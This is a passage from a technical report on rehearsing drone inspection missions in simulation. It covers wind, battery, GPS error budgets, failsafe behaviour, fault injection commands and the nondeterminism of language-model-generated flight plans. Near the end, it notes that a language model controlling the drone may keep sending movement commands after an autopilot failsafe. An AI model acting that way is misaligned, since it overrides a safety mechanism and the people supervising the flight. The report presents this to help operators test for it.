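Planning software is starting to include such calculations. *GeoWind2Plan* (2026) predicts the wind around city buildings in three dimensions, plans energy-saving routes, and scores them against a detailed airflow simulation. Its power model leaves out gust loading and brief turbulence. It uses this model for both planning and scoring, which is a fair way to measure the value of better wind information but can't reveal an error in the model itself.

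Simple simulators also treat each rotor as if it were alone in undisturbed air. In forward flight, the rear rotors often work in air that the front ones have already pushed down, so they need more power. Close to the ground, the air cushion under the drone lets the rotors produce the same lift with less power. This ground effect can make a real drone float or wobble just before touchdown. It lasts only seconds on the mast mission, so it affects the landing much more than the total energy use.

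### Simulated wind compared with real wind

Few studies compare the same mission in matching simulated and real wind, so there is no reliable estimate of how much worse an aircraft will perform in reality than in simulation. *Evaluation of a weather plugin in Gazebo* found a wind plugin satisfactory for PX4 flights, but based this on virtual experiments involving tilt and speed.

*Adaptive SINDy* (2026) comes closer, measuring how far a drone strays from circles, figures of eight and spirals both in Gazebo and in real flight. However, the simulation applies a calculated force, while the real test used a tiny Crazyflie drone surrounded by fans that blew at 1 to 2 m/s. Any difference between the simulated and real errors could therefore come from the wind as easily as from the simulator. Results at such low wind speeds are also a poor guide to how a 2 kg drone would fly on a hill.

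In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a neural network learned to control a drone in a simulation with a constant, uniform disturbance. The real wind was more complex and less steady, but the network adapted after two or three updates. A larger, heavier quadrotor initially tracked its path poorly because it differed so much from the simulated drone. PX4 and ArduPilot don't retrain their controllers this way during a waypoint mission, so the operator has to allow for differences between simulation and real flight beforehand.

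*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Trajectory Tracking* (2026) reports real flights of a fixed-wing aircraft in winds of 3 to 10 m/s, with a position error of 3 to 5 m for most of the flight shown. A quadrotor can stop and hover, so it should do better near the mast. But the corrected mast flight cleared its 8 m limit by only 0.6 m in still air, so even a fraction of that error would use up the margin.

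### From a fixed drain to a realistic battery

The simplest simulated battery, like PX4's, loses charge at a fixed rate. In an older forum thread, *PX4 SITL measure time in the air*, Magnus noted that the drain depended on neither thrust nor load, and a reply called the simulation "quite rudimentary". A reply in *Why in SITL, battery doesn't drop below 61%* explains that developers hadn't made the simulation more realistic because the current depends on the motors, the propellers, the weight and many other factors.

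Project AirSim offers a fixed drain too, but it can also calculate the power from the rotors:

power = coefficient × number of rotors × torque × rotation speed + constant

The constant covers the computer and sensors, and the operator adjusts the coefficient until the total matches the real aircraft. This makes hard flying use more energy than easy flying. The formula does not describe the battery itself, and the documentation includes a warning that it isn't meant for battery modelling.

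A better model includes voltage sag, the drop in voltage when the battery delivers a large current. Gazebo's *LinearBatteryPlugin Class Reference* lists settings for a voltage that falls steadily as the battery discharges and for an internal resistance R, which lowers the voltage by I × R at a current I. The aircraft still needs its 300 W, so it draws more current when the voltage drops, and the battery loses more energy as heat.

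Cold and age raise a battery's internal resistance. Suppose the mast drone's battery has 14.8 V before sag and a resistance of 0.03 ohms when warm. To deliver 300 W, it supplies 21.2 A at 14.2 V and loses about 13 W as heat. If cold triples the resistance, it supplies 23.7 A at 12.7 V and loses about 50 W. A battery that delivers 80 Wh when warm would then deliver about 72 Wh. It could deliver even less, because the low voltage may trigger a cut-off before the battery is empty.

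Gazebo's battery has no setting for temperature or age, but the operator can imitate both by raising the resistance and lowering the capacity. The battery's load is a fixed number of watts, so wind doesn't change the power drawn, which is less realistic than Project AirSim's rotor formula.

The most complete models connect the autopilot's commands to the aircraft's motion and battery use. *Enhancing Multirotor Drone Efficiency* (2025) uses the autopilot's command to set the fraction of the battery voltage that reaches each motor. The motor's speed depends on that voltage and on the propeller's resistance to turning. The propeller produces thrust, and the aircraft's motion in turn changes the airflow through the propeller. The power used is the battery current times the voltage. Unlike a simple battery percentage, this kind of model captures the drop in the motors' maximum thrust as the voltage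 sags. An aircraft flying home into the wind may therefore need the most thrust when the least is available.

### The energy for the mast mission

The energy calculation needs no simulator. Assume that the aircraft flies at 10 m/s relative to the air and uses 300 W throughout. The mast is 2 km away and the battery has 80 Wh of usable energy. The flight out and back takes 400 s in calm air, and photographing the mast takes another 300 s, for a total of 700 s. Dividing by 3,600 converts watt-seconds into watt-hours:

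300 W × 700 s ÷ 3,600 = 58 Wh

Now add a 6 m/s headwind on the way out, which becomes a tailwind on the way home. The aircraft covers the ground at 4 m/s going out and 16 m/s coming back:

- Out: 2,000 ÷ 4 = 500 s
- Photographs: 300 s
- Home: 2,000 ÷ 16 = 125 s

The mission takes 925 s in total and uses 77 Wh. The tailwind saves 75 s, but the headwind adds 300 s. A steady crosswind of 6 m/s adds less time. The aircraft has to point partly into the wind, which reduces its ground speed to 8 m/s, so the mission takes 800 s and uses 67 Wh.

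The warm battery gets the aircraft home with 3 Wh left. The cold battery holds 72 Wh and runs out after 864 s, when the aircraft is still almost 1 km from the launch point.

| Headwind out, tailwind home | Time | Energy | Left in warm battery (80 Wh) | Left in cold battery (72 Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 700 s | 58 Wh | 22 Wh | 14 Wh |
| 2 m/s | 717 s | 60 Wh | 20 Wh | 12 Wh |
| 4 m/s | 776 s | 65 Wh | 15 Wh | 7 Wh |
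| 6 m/s | 925 s | 77 Wh | 3 Wh | 5 Wh short |
| 8 m/s | 1,411 s | 118 Wh | 38 Wh short | 46 Wh short |

The energy needed rises steeply as the wind approaches the aircraft's own airspeed, so small errors matter. At 6 m/s, the warm battery is also insufficient if the aircraft uses 312 W instead of 300 W, an error of only 4%. It is insufficient at 300 W too if the wind is 6.5 m/s instead of 6 m/s, which raises the energy needed to 83 Wh.

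An aircraft can estimate the wind from its own motion to within about 0.5 m/s at best. *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) tested such an estimator on 50 simulated drones. The typical error was around 0.5 m/s or less in half of the trials, and much larger when the aircraft's drag figures were wrong. Because wind estimates are this uncertain, a simulated flight that lands with 3 Wh left should count as a failure.

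### When the autopilot holds ground speed

Multicopter autopilots usually hold a set speed over the ground, not through the air. At 10 m/s over the ground, the mission takes 700 s in any wind the aircraft can manage. Wind affects power use instead. With a 6 m/s headwind on the way out and the same wind behind it on the way back, the drone flies at 16 m/s and then 4 m/s relative to the air.

Suppose the aircraft's logs show 450 W at 16 m/s and 280 W at 4 m/s, with 300 W during the photographs. The flight out takes 25 Wh, the photographs 25 Wh and the flight home just under 16 Wh. The total is about 66 Wh, 11 Wh less than at constant airspeed. Flying faster into the headwind saves energy here because it cuts the outbound flight from 500 s to 200 s. It still saves energy as long as the outbound power is below about 660 W.

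In this case, a simulated battery with a fixed drain would wrongly show the same 58 Wh at every wind speed, because the flight time never changes. An operator who tested winds from 0 to 6 m/s could conclude that wind has no effect on the battery.

In a strong enough wind, the autopilot can no longer hold its ground speed, because it limits how far the aircraft may tilt, and the tilt provides the force against the wind. The simulated 2.59 kg quadrotor in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) has a limit of 35°. With the same limit, the 2 kg mast drone, which weighs 19.6 N, can push forwards with 19.6 × tan 35°, or 13.7 N, while holding its height. Its top airspeed is therefore 16.6 m/s, where the drag of 0.05 times the airspeed squared reaches 13.7 N.

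The drone can just maintain its planned ground speed in a 6 m/s headwind, which requires an airspeed of 16 m/s. In a 12 m/s headwind, its ground speed falls to 4.6 m/s and the flight out takes about 437 s. At roughly 470 W, the flight out alone uses 57 Wh, and the warm battery runs out before the drone finishes taking the photographs. Motor power can limit airspeed more than tilt does, particularly when the battery voltage sags, because at a 35° tilt the rotors must produce 22% more thrust than in a level hover.

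An error in the drag model can change this limit substantially. Some simple simulators make drag proportional to airspeed instead of to its square. If the operator matches such a model to the real drag at 10 m/s, the simulated drone reaches about 27 m/s at the same tilt. It would then reach the mast on schedule in a wind that would stop the real drone.

### Low-battery reactions

According to a forum thread titled *Hello Guys*, PX4's default battery thresholds are 15% for low, 7% for critical and 5% for emergency. By default, PX4's simulated battery doesn't drop below 50%, so the low-battery failsafe never triggers, however long the mission takes.

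To simulate battery drain, the operator sets SIM_BAT_MIN_PCT to 0 and sets the drain time with SIM_BAT_DRAIN. At a constant 300 W, 80 Wh lasts 960 s and 72 Wh lasts 864 s. For a more realistic simulation, the operator can switch off PX4's simulated battery and use a separate program to send battery readings to the autopilot over MAVLink. That program can calculate the readings from the power measured at each airspeed.

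The percentage thresholds are a poor safeguard for a mission 2 km away. Suppose the battery reading is accurate, and the autopilot starts the return at 7% and lands immediately at 5%. On the windy flight with the cold battery, the aircraft reaches 7% seconds after it has started home. It reaches 5% about 330 m from the mast and lands where it is, nearly 1.7 km from the launch point.

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a better option called distance-aware return. It compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, plus a margin. On the same flight, the trip home takes 125 s, so the aircraft should turn back by 739 s, while it is still photographing the mast. It misses the last minute of photographs but gets home.

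This failsafe needs the battery's capacity to estimate the remaining time, but PX4 leaves the capacity unset by default. Without the estimate, the failsafe never triggers and gives no warning. It was also off by default in PX4 1.17, but version 1.18 includes it in the recommended low-battery action, COM_LOW_BAT_ACT = 3.

The capacity entered must match what the battery can deliver on the day. If the autopilot counts the charge used and assumes a capacity of 80 Wh, it will show 10% remaining when the cold battery is empty. On the flight above, it would estimate 160 s of flight left after the photographs, when the battery had only 64 s. A voltage reading may correct some of this error, but the operator should still enter the cold battery's capacity.

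### Procedure for the mast mission

1. Measure the power. On a calm day, fly the real aircraft with its camera at several steady speeds, including a hover, and multiply the logged current by the voltage. Fly each speed in both directions and average the two, which removes most of the effect of any light wind. The logs must reach the highest airspeed the mission needs, here 16 m/s.

2. Check the fit on different flights. *A Modular Energy Aware Framework for Multicopter Modeling* (2025) fitted its model to indoor hovering with sudden height changes, then tested it on outdoor rectangles at 19 and 43 km/h. Even there the aircraft couldn't hold its height while braking and accelerating, so a model of level flight would have missed part of the energy. The operator can compare the predicted and measured energy of a past inspection and add the difference to the reserve.

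3. Measure the battery. Record how many watt-hours the oldest battery delivers before its minimum voltage, at the lowest temperature at which the operator intends to fly.

4. Sweep the wind up to the flight limit. If the limit is 8 m/s, four speeds in steps of 2 m/s and eight directions make 32 runs, plus one in calm air. Use the wind expected at the mast's height, not the reading at the launch point. Then repeat the worst few cases with different random turbulence, and check the distance to the guy wires as well as the energy.

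5. Require a stated reserve, written down before the runs. With 20% of the warm battery, or 16 Wh, the constant-airspeed mission passes only in headwinds up to about 3.8 m/s. Holding ground speed in a 6 m/s headwind leaves 14 Wh, which also fails.

6. Change the mission if it doesn't fit. The cold battery can't meet the 16 Wh reserve even in calm air. Cutting the time at the mast from 300 s to 120 s saves 15 Wh, and the cold battery then passes in headwinds up to about 5 m/s at constant airspeed.

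## Satellite positioning and sensor errors

The wind and battery tests rely on the autopilot having an accurate position for the aircraft. Simulated sensors rarely produce a lasting position error unless someone configures one.

### Errors that average out and errors that last

In the forum thread *No GPS noise in Gazebo Sim*, a user quotes the code that adds random noise to each reading in PX4's simulated satellite receiver. The typical error is 0.2 m in each horizontal direction and 0.5 m in height.

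The state estimator combines many readings, so independent errors mostly cancel out. If one reading has a typical error of σ, the average of n readings has one of σ/√n. A typical error of 1 m shrinks to 0.1 m over 100 readings, which take 20 seconds at five readings a second. But if a reflected signal shifts every reading 3 m north for several minutes, the average of 100 readings is still 3 m off.

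Many real errors wander slowly. MathWorks models this in its simulated GPS receiver with a Gauss–Markov process, in which each error keeps most of the previous one:

e_new = a × e_old + σ × √(1 − a²) × r, where a = exp(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time between readings, τ sets how slowly the error fades, and r is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With σ = 1 m and τ = 60 s, the average of the same 100 readings still has a typical error of 0.95 m.

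*A Modular Dual-Camera Pipeline for Micro-Inspection Using Aerial Robots* (2026) describes adding independent GPS noise of up to 1 m to a PX4 simulation and measuring how much of the target surface the inspection camera still covered. Such noise makes the aircraft wobble, so it tests how well the camera mount compensates. A lasting error instead aims the camera at the wrong place without causing any wobble. The camera in that study has a 12° field of view, which covers a strip 2.1 m wide at a distance of 10 m, so a sideways error of just over 1 m would put the intended target outside the picture.

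### Where real errors come from

Satellite signals bounce off walls, vehicles and hillsides. Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases in *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons*. If the receiver gets both the direct signal and a reflection, the mixture can make the satellite seem nearer or farther than it is. If something blocks the direct signal, the receiver may track only the reflection, which makes the satellite seem farther than it is. The error depends on the surroundings, so no single correction works everywhere.

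If a signal from a satellite 60° above the horizon reflects off a wall 10 m behind the aircraft, it travels 2 × 10 × cos 60° = 10 m farther than the direct signal. The effect on the calculated position depends on the other satellites. *An Accelerated Camera 3DMA Framework for Efficient Urban GNSS Multipath Estimation* (2025) gives position errors of more than 10 m for streets between tall buildings. An open steel mast on a hill should reflect much less than a row of glass façades.

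Motion sensors may not correct the large position errors caused by reflected satellite signals. In *GNSS Array-Based Multipath Detection Employing UKF on Manifolds* (2025), adding real motion-sensor data to a simulated city drive did not remove these errors.

Other sensors have lasting errors too. The sizes below are worked examples for the mast mission.

| Sensor | Usual simulation | Real error | Possible effect at the mast |
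|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | True direction plus noise | Steel and motor currents distort the magnetic field | A 10° error aims the camera 1.8 m to one side at 10 m |
| Barometer | Noise, sometimes with drift | Weather, temperature and wind change the pressure reading | A change of 0.25 hPa looks like 2 m of height |
| Accelerometer | Noise plus a slowly changing bias | Vibration and temperature add further errors | An error of 0.05 m/s² grows to 2.5 m after 10 s without other position data |
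| Satellite receiver | No delay or a fixed one | The delay differs from the autopilot's setting | An error of 100 ms means 1 m at 10 m/s |

PX4 corrects some sensor errors. According to its estimator guide, it uses satellite height to remove barometer drift, and it can stop using the compass if the heading doesn't match the aircraft's movement. Both corrections rely on good satellite data.

To make simulated motion sensors more realistic, *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) includes noise and drift values measured from two real units. The effects of temperature, vibration and mounting are harder to simulate. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), which tests navigation without satellites, reports that its virtual sensors don't fully reproduce these effects or electromagnetic interference. Its simulation also ran with artificial gyroscope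 drift switched off.

Interference needs special attention at a radio mast. A jammer masks the weak satellite signals with noise, while a spoofer imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position. A strong transmitter can also cause interference unintentionally. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* includes the log of a real flight in which interference, probably from a nearby high-powered radio tower, made the GPS report wrong positions and speeds, and the aircraft switched to landing. The operator should ask the mast's owner which transmitters will be on and whether any can be switched off.

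### Simulated readings compared with real ones

Mahajan, Unjhawala and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of real and simulated sensor readings in *Quantifying the Sim2real Gap for GPS and IMU Sensors*. They drove a small car across grass 30 times and repeated the runs in simulation with five GPS models. They then gave the real and simulated readings to the same state estimator and scored the difference in the size and pattern of its speed errors, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

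| Simulated position error | Does the receiver also report its uncertainty? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | No | 0.155 |
| Independent noise | Yes | 0.063 |
| Wandering error | No | 0.043 |
| Wandering error | Yes | 0.048 |
| None (AirSim's model) | Yes | 0.039 |

Adding independent noise to the simulated positions matched reality worst. AirSim's perfect positions matched best, but only because the real receiver, with help from a base station, was accurate to about 3 cm. Near a reflecting wall, assuming perfect positions would greatly underestimate the receiver's error.

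Mahajan and colleagues also replayed the recorded GPS data from ten of the drives alongside simulated motion sensors. The score was 0.021, so the simulated sensors were a good substitute in this case. But a drone's propellers shake its sensors in ways that a small car doesn't, and the study measured errors in speed, not position.

A simulator can also calculate satellite signal reflections from a 3D model of the site. *An Open-Source Gazebo Plugin for GNSS Multipath Signal Emulation* (2022) compares such a calculation with measurements from a real receiver in Hong Kong. The plugin reproduced the character of the noise and the places where reception was poor, but not the exact positions the receiver reported. It is therefore accurate enough for choosing where to test a reception fault, but not for predicting which way position errors will push the aircraft.

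A simulator can replay recorded position errors instead of generating them from a formula. Parrot's *GPS*, from its drone simulator documentation, lists recordings of good, medium and bad reception. An operator can make a similar recording by leaving the aircraft on a surveyed point for ten minutes and subtracting the true position from each reading. A recording from the launch field won't include reflections or interference at the mast.

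### The clearance budget

The planned distance from the mast is 10 m. Suppose the operator allows 3 m for position error, 2 m for wind drift and 2 m for map error, slightly more than the average error on the Michigan farm. If all three push the aircraft towards the mast, the remaining distance is:

10 − (3 + 2 + 2) = 3 m

If the errors are independent, they will rarely all reach their full size in the same direction, so the operator can combine their squares:

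10 − √(3² + 2² + 2²) = 10 − 4.1 = 5.9 m

The second sum is right if the errors vary randomly around zero, have unrelated causes, and the three allowances each cover the same share of flights, for example 95%. The combined 4.1 m then also covers about 95% of flights. The first sum is right if the allowances are upper limits and the aircraft must miss the mast even when every error reaches its limit. It is also the safer choice if the errors share a cause, such as when the map was made with a satellite receiver affected by the same reflections.

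Repeated inspections need a third version of the calculation, because a map error is the same on every flight. Subtracting the map error in full and combining only the other two errors as a root sum of squares leaves 10 − 2 − √(3² + 2²) = 4.4 m. For a first flight at a new mast, when nobody has measured how the errors behave, the operator should plan on 3 m.

The calculation should start from the closest approach, which is 7.1 m in the original plan because the path cuts the corners. If the errors add up, that leaves about 0.1 m, less than half the width of the drone. The guy wire is only 2 m from the southern viewpoint, so that viewpoint fails under every version.

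The 3 m allowance for position error also needs checking. By default, PX4 accepts satellite data with a reported horizontal error of up to 3 m, although 0.8 m is typical. The reported error is a standard deviation, so at this limit about 5% of errors exceed 6 m. Lowering the limit, GNSS_REQ_EPH, to 1.5 m would fit the allowance better. It won't catch every signal reflection, because a receiver can report a small error while its position is badly wrong.

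### Losing position at the mast

When satellite data stop, the autopilot can continue for a short time on its motion sensors, but its position error grows quickly. The drone's response then depends on the autopilot and its settings.

ArduPilot calculates how far the compass, position and speed readings differ from its predictions. If any two of the three differences exceed a threshold for one second, a failsafe triggers. By default, the failsafe lands an aircraft that is flying a mission.

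ArduPilot also has a failsafe that can bring the aircraft part of the way home without satellites. According to ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, the aircraft flies normally for 7 to 10 seconds, then heads home using estimated speed and wind. It continues home even if GPS recovers, and lands if it hasn't arrived within a set time. With a limit of 30 seconds and a speed of 10 m/s, it would cover only 300 m of the 2 km from the mast.

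PX4 declares the position invalid if it has gone too long without a suitable reading or if the estimated error grows too large. It then tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it can't return, it tries to land, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends. A basic quadcopter that has lost satellite positioning may therefore come down without being able to correct for wind.

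In the forum thread *Failsafe Triggered*, a PX4 user reported from a log that the estimator stopped using GPS data for 5 to 6 seconds, the speed estimate then became invalid, and the autopilot began a "blind land". The user blamed the estimator software, not poor reception.

Landing on the spot is dangerous at the southern viewpoint because the guy wire passes directly below the aircraft, at a height of 26.7 m and 10 m from the mast. An aircraft descending from 30 m would hit the wire after 3.3 m, even in still air. A rehearsal without a positioning failure would never show this, because the planned path doesn't reach the wire. The operator should check what is underneath every point near the mast and move any viewpoint that is above a wire.

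The estimator can also underestimate its own error. In *Neat experiements with fixed wing loss of GPS*, a tester switched off GPS on a real plane running an old PX4 version. The plane circled for more than six minutes before the failsafe acted, and the tester judged the estimator's error figure too optimistic.

### When the plan keeps sending commands

If the mission is an uploaded waypoint file, the autopilot itself interrupts it when a failsafe triggers. Recovery still needs a test, because when PX4's newer GNSS check is set to return or land, the aircraft first holds its position. If the fault clears during the hold, the mission resumes without anyone approving it.

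A program on a second computer may not detect the failsafe. ArduPilot will not enter its autonomous modes while the fault lasts, but a program that keeps requesting one may succeed as soon as reception returns. The drone could then abandon its landing and fly to the next viewpoint. Noisy GPS caused similar switching in the SaFUZZ tests.

Commands based on the current position are especially risky. If the program reads a position that is 20 m off and sets a target 10 m east of it, the target will still be 20 m off after GPS recovers. In *LOITER behavior after GPS glitch*, an ArduPilot user reported a similar problem in simulation, where a false position shifted the target and the drone flew to the wrong place once the fault cleared. Someone who repeated the steps saw no movement, so the operator should test the drone's exact firmware version.

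The safest rule is for the program to stop sending movement commands and wait for a person after any mode change it didn't request. Ordinary code should enforce this, since a language model may keep sending commands.

### Injecting positioning faults

The operator can trigger these faults in SITL. PX4 requires SYS_FAILURE_EN to be on.

| Fault | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | `failure gps off`, then `failure gps ok` | Set SIM_GPS1_ENABLE to 0, then 1 |
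| Jump | No built-in command | Change SIM_GPS1_GLTCH_X |
| Slow drift | No built-in command | Change SIM_GPS1_GLTCH_X in small steps |
| Compass fault | `failure mag off` or `failure mag stuck` | Raise SIM_MAG_RND |
| Vibration | `failure accel garbage` in the development version | Set SIM_VIB_MOT_MAX and SIM_ACC1_RND |

PX4 also has a `failure gps wrong` command, but its effect depends on the version. One PX4 guide describes a position error of about 111 km. In the newer version, according to *System Failure Injection*, the command changes the reported fix type and jamming state but not the position. Neither version produces a 3 m position error. To test one, a developer has to add an offset to the simulated receiver's code where it adds random noise.

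In ArduPilot, GLTCH_X shifts the latitude in degrees, so a 3 m shift is about 0.000027. A value of −0.000027 puts the reading 3 m too far south, and the autopilot moves the aircraft 3 m north to compensate. At the southern viewpoint, the operator should therefore use the negative value to push the aircraft towards the mast.

A fault's duration matters as much as its size. ArduPilot rejects a sudden jump at first, but if the jump lasts about 7 seconds, the estimator usually accepts the new position. The failsafe needs two bad readings, so a jump in position alone may not trigger it, and the aircraft would then steer by the false position. A 3 m drift over a minute may be too slow for the estimator to reject.

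The operator should inject each fault during take-off, halfway to the mast, at the southern viewpoint, at a corner and during landing. In *GPS Loss Leads to Severe Position Drift*, a user who injected a fault during take-off in SITL saw about 30 m of drift. Dropouts and 20 m jumps should last 5 seconds in one run and 15 in another, and the 3 m drift should build up over one minute in one run and five in another. Testing three faults at five moments with two durations takes 30 runs, or two and a half hours at 5 minutes each.

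A run passes only if it meets all these conditions:

- **The fault took effect.** PX4 can accept an injection command that its simulator then ignores. The receiver's data in the log must show the fault, or the run doesn't count.
- **The aircraft kept its distance.** The operator must measure this on the true track, which ArduPilot stores in the log under the name SIM, according to *Ardupilot sitl gps json*. The usual 8 m limit is too strict here because the run already includes position error and wind. Subtracting those 5 m leaves a limit of 3 m, of which 2 m covers map error.
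- **The autopilot reacted as expected.** The operator should write down the expected flight mode and the time limit before the run. For the slow drift, the expected reaction may be none.
- **The plan stayed quiet.** The program or model sent no movement command after the failsafe until a person approved it.
- **The aircraft came down somewhere clear.** The descent must avoid wires as well as the landing spot itself.

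A generated program may also check signal quality before it continues. In *Is it possible to simulate HDOP error(degradation) in SITL?*, an ArduPilot user changed six GPS settings, but HDOP, a measure of satellite geometry, stayed at 1.21. Such a simulation would never test a program's code for pausing when HDOP is high.

Some failsafes also need testing in real flight. In *I tested the Dead Reckoning Failsafe project today*, a user switched off GPS on a real aircraft and expected it to fly home, but the estimator failsafe acted instead, which the user traced to the settings for a two-antenna GPS that also supplied the heading. In *Bug*, another user reported that the estimator failsafe didn't trigger in SITL as it did in real flight when camera-based positioning failed. ArduPilot describes how to assign GPS to a switch on the remote control. The operator can use this switch to test the failsafe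 over an open field, with a pilot ready to take over, before the aircraft goes near the mast.

### Missions that depend on recognising something

Simulated images are often too clean to test a program that has to recognise a damaged antenna and then move closer.

*OrthoTrack* (2026) estimates a drone's path by matching its video to public aerial photographs. It makes simulated video harder by adding slow drift and fast vibration to the camera's path, blurring the image at speeds above 15 m/s, and including sudden gusts that turn the camera by up to 0.8°. At a distance of 10 m, a 0.8° turn moves the camera's aim by 14 cm.

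There is less evidence on how much recognition worsens in real flight. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow written or spoken instructions, cites a significant drop in performance from simulation to real flight. It attributes part of the drop to a mismatch between the model's decisions and the flight controller, so the camera isn't the only cause. Drift in the estimated position, processing delays and image distortion can add to the drop.

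The operator can test recognition without flying by running the program on real photographs from past mast inspections, then on simulated ones from matching positions. If it finds 95 of 100 damaged antennas in the simulated images but only 70 in the real ones, then however well the aircraft flies, the simulation makes recognition too easy.

The operator can then make the simulated program miss 30% of antennas. Some test runs should also make every attempt fail from the side where the sun is behind the antenna, because three photographs taken from there may all fail for the same reason. If the misses were independent, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time.

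## Differences between the plan tested and the plan flown

All the tests so far apply to one plan, flown by one version of the autopilot in one simulated copy of the site. If the plan, the autopilot or the site changes between the last simulated flight and take-off, the aircraft may do something that the tests did not cover. Some changes are easy to see, such as a waypoint that the operator moves on the morning of the flight, but others are harder to notice, such as a new language model released under an old name.

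### Asking the model again

The simplest mistake is to test one plan and fly another. An operator might test a plan in the office, then type the same request at the launch site and upload the new plan the model generates. If the model gives a bad plan once in ten answers, the new plan has a 10% chance of being bad, however well the first one did in simulation.

Language models write text in small pieces, or tokens, and usually choose each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Even then, models reached over the internet can give different answers to the same request, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the provider processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the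 order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A tiny difference can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may change.

msuiche reports in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* that the laboratory's researchers sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. Running the model on one's own computers doesn't fully solve this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors can also change the answers.

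Two versions of a generated mission can differ in their text and still produce the same flight. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero. All were correct, and they differed only in details such as variable names and comments. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96% in three repeated runs, even though users can't set its temperature.

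Repeated runs can succeed at a steady rate and still produce different flights. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency (whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike) from trajectory consistency (whether they take similar steps). For example, one plan might circle a mast clockwise and the next anticlockwise. Both flights could produce four good photographs, but gust tests run on the first plan near the guy wires would not cover the second.

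The model may also disappear or change. During Ramos Silva and Burke's work, Google withdrew the Pro model they had intended to test, so they used a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reached some other models through a broker, which chose which company ran each model and at what numerical precision. The same model name could therefore refer to a slightly different model on another day.

### Changes between the laptop and the aircraft

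Saving the file that passed means the model doesn't have to generate the plan again, but the copy on the aircraft can still differ from the saved file. MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol* lists several ways this can happen with ArduPilot. For example, if an upload fails partway, the autopilot may hold a mixture of the old mission and the new one. Suppose the aircraft still has the first mast plan, at 30 m above the launch point, and the link drops during the upload of the corrected plan, at 42 m. The aircraft could then fly the last part of its circuit at the old height, only 18 m above the ground there.

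ArduPilot also accepts commands that the type of vehicle doesn't support, then skips them in flight. If it skips the camera command, the aircraft flies the right route but takes no photographs.

Even an identical file can produce a different flight. The mast plan gives heights above the launch point, so an operator who launches from a spot 5 m lower on the slope lowers the whole route by 5 m. Ramos Silva and Burke found five cases in their own code where a confused height reference turned a target 20 m above the launch point into one below the ground. In one case, the reference had moved because an autopilot resets it to the place where it last armed.

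A firmware update can change what a number means, as when ArduPilot 4.7.0 renamed many parameters and changed their units. According to ArduPilot's *Copter-4.7.0 released!*, WPNAV_SPEED, the speed between waypoints in centimetres per second, became WP_SPD, in metres per second. One mission Ramos Silva and Burke gave their models was to look up WPNAV_SPEED and increase it by 10. On older firmware, that makes the aircraft 10 cm/s faster. If a model applied the same request to WP_SPD, the mast drone's speed setting would go from 10 to 20 m/s.

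The autopilot converts its own stored values after the update, but it can't convert those in the operator's scripts. ArduPilot's *Parameter Name Changes* warns about ARMING_CHECK, which listed the safety checks to run before arming. Its replacement, ARMING_SKIPCHK, lists the checks to skip, so a script that copies the old value across could switch off the checks the operator wanted. PX4 updates carry similar risks. Version 1.17 removed one range-finder setting and reduced the default of another from 0.1 m to 0.01 m.

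Operators also make small edits. An operator in a hurry might delete the extra waypoint at the south-east corner because the aircraft takes no photograph there. The route on the screen barely changes, but the aircraft again passes 7.1 m from the mast. Researchers also change plans for practical reasons. AeroEval's flights with a Tello covered shorter distances than the simulated ones.

### Frozen plans and models that decide in flight

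A plan is frozen if the operator saves the exact file that passed in simulation and nothing rewrites it before or during the flight. A waypoint file is the clearest example. A program can also be frozen, although in flight it may take a branch that no simulation run reached. If the program queries a language model for its next action, only part of the plan is frozen.

When the model decides in flight, the operator can freeze its instructions but not its decisions, so each rehearsal is only a sample. If all n runs pass, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a success rate, is

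n / (n + 1.96²).

Five passes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. Fifty passes in fifty runs raise that lower limit to 93%. These figures apply only to the conditions in the simulator, and the count starts again when the model or prompt changes.

A frozen plan can't handle events that nobody foresaw. Ramos Silva and Burke found that when the system rejected a command or a command failed in an ordinary simulated mission, the models still completed the mission in 46 of 67 cases on ArduPilot and 39 of 74 on PX4. The ability to recover is valuable in a search for a missing person. At the mast, where the route is known and the safe response to most surprises is to return home, it matters much less than knowing exactly what the aircraft will do.

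### DroneServer in simulation

Ramos Silva and Burke's study of their system, DroneServer, is the largest test of models that command the aircraft step by step. In each trial, a script gave the model one fixed request, and the model then chose every flight command. Six of the ten missions were a hover, a flight to a waypoint, a square, a return from a distance, an uploaded waypoint mission and a change to a parameter. Two tested whether the system would prevent something dangerous, and the other two were a flight to the nearest hospital and a long survey.

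The eleven core models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Grok 4.20 counts as two because it flew with and without its reasoning mode. Each model flew eight of the missions five times on simulated ArduPilot and five times on simulated PX4, which left 863 scored trials after those with technical faults were excluded. Smaller tests, including the hospital and survey missions, brought the total to 1,037, of which 1,010 were simulated.

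| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Six ordinary missions, ArduPilot | 75.9% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Six ordinary missions, PX4 | 60.0% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Flight to the nearest hospital, ArduPilot | 37 of 51 passed |
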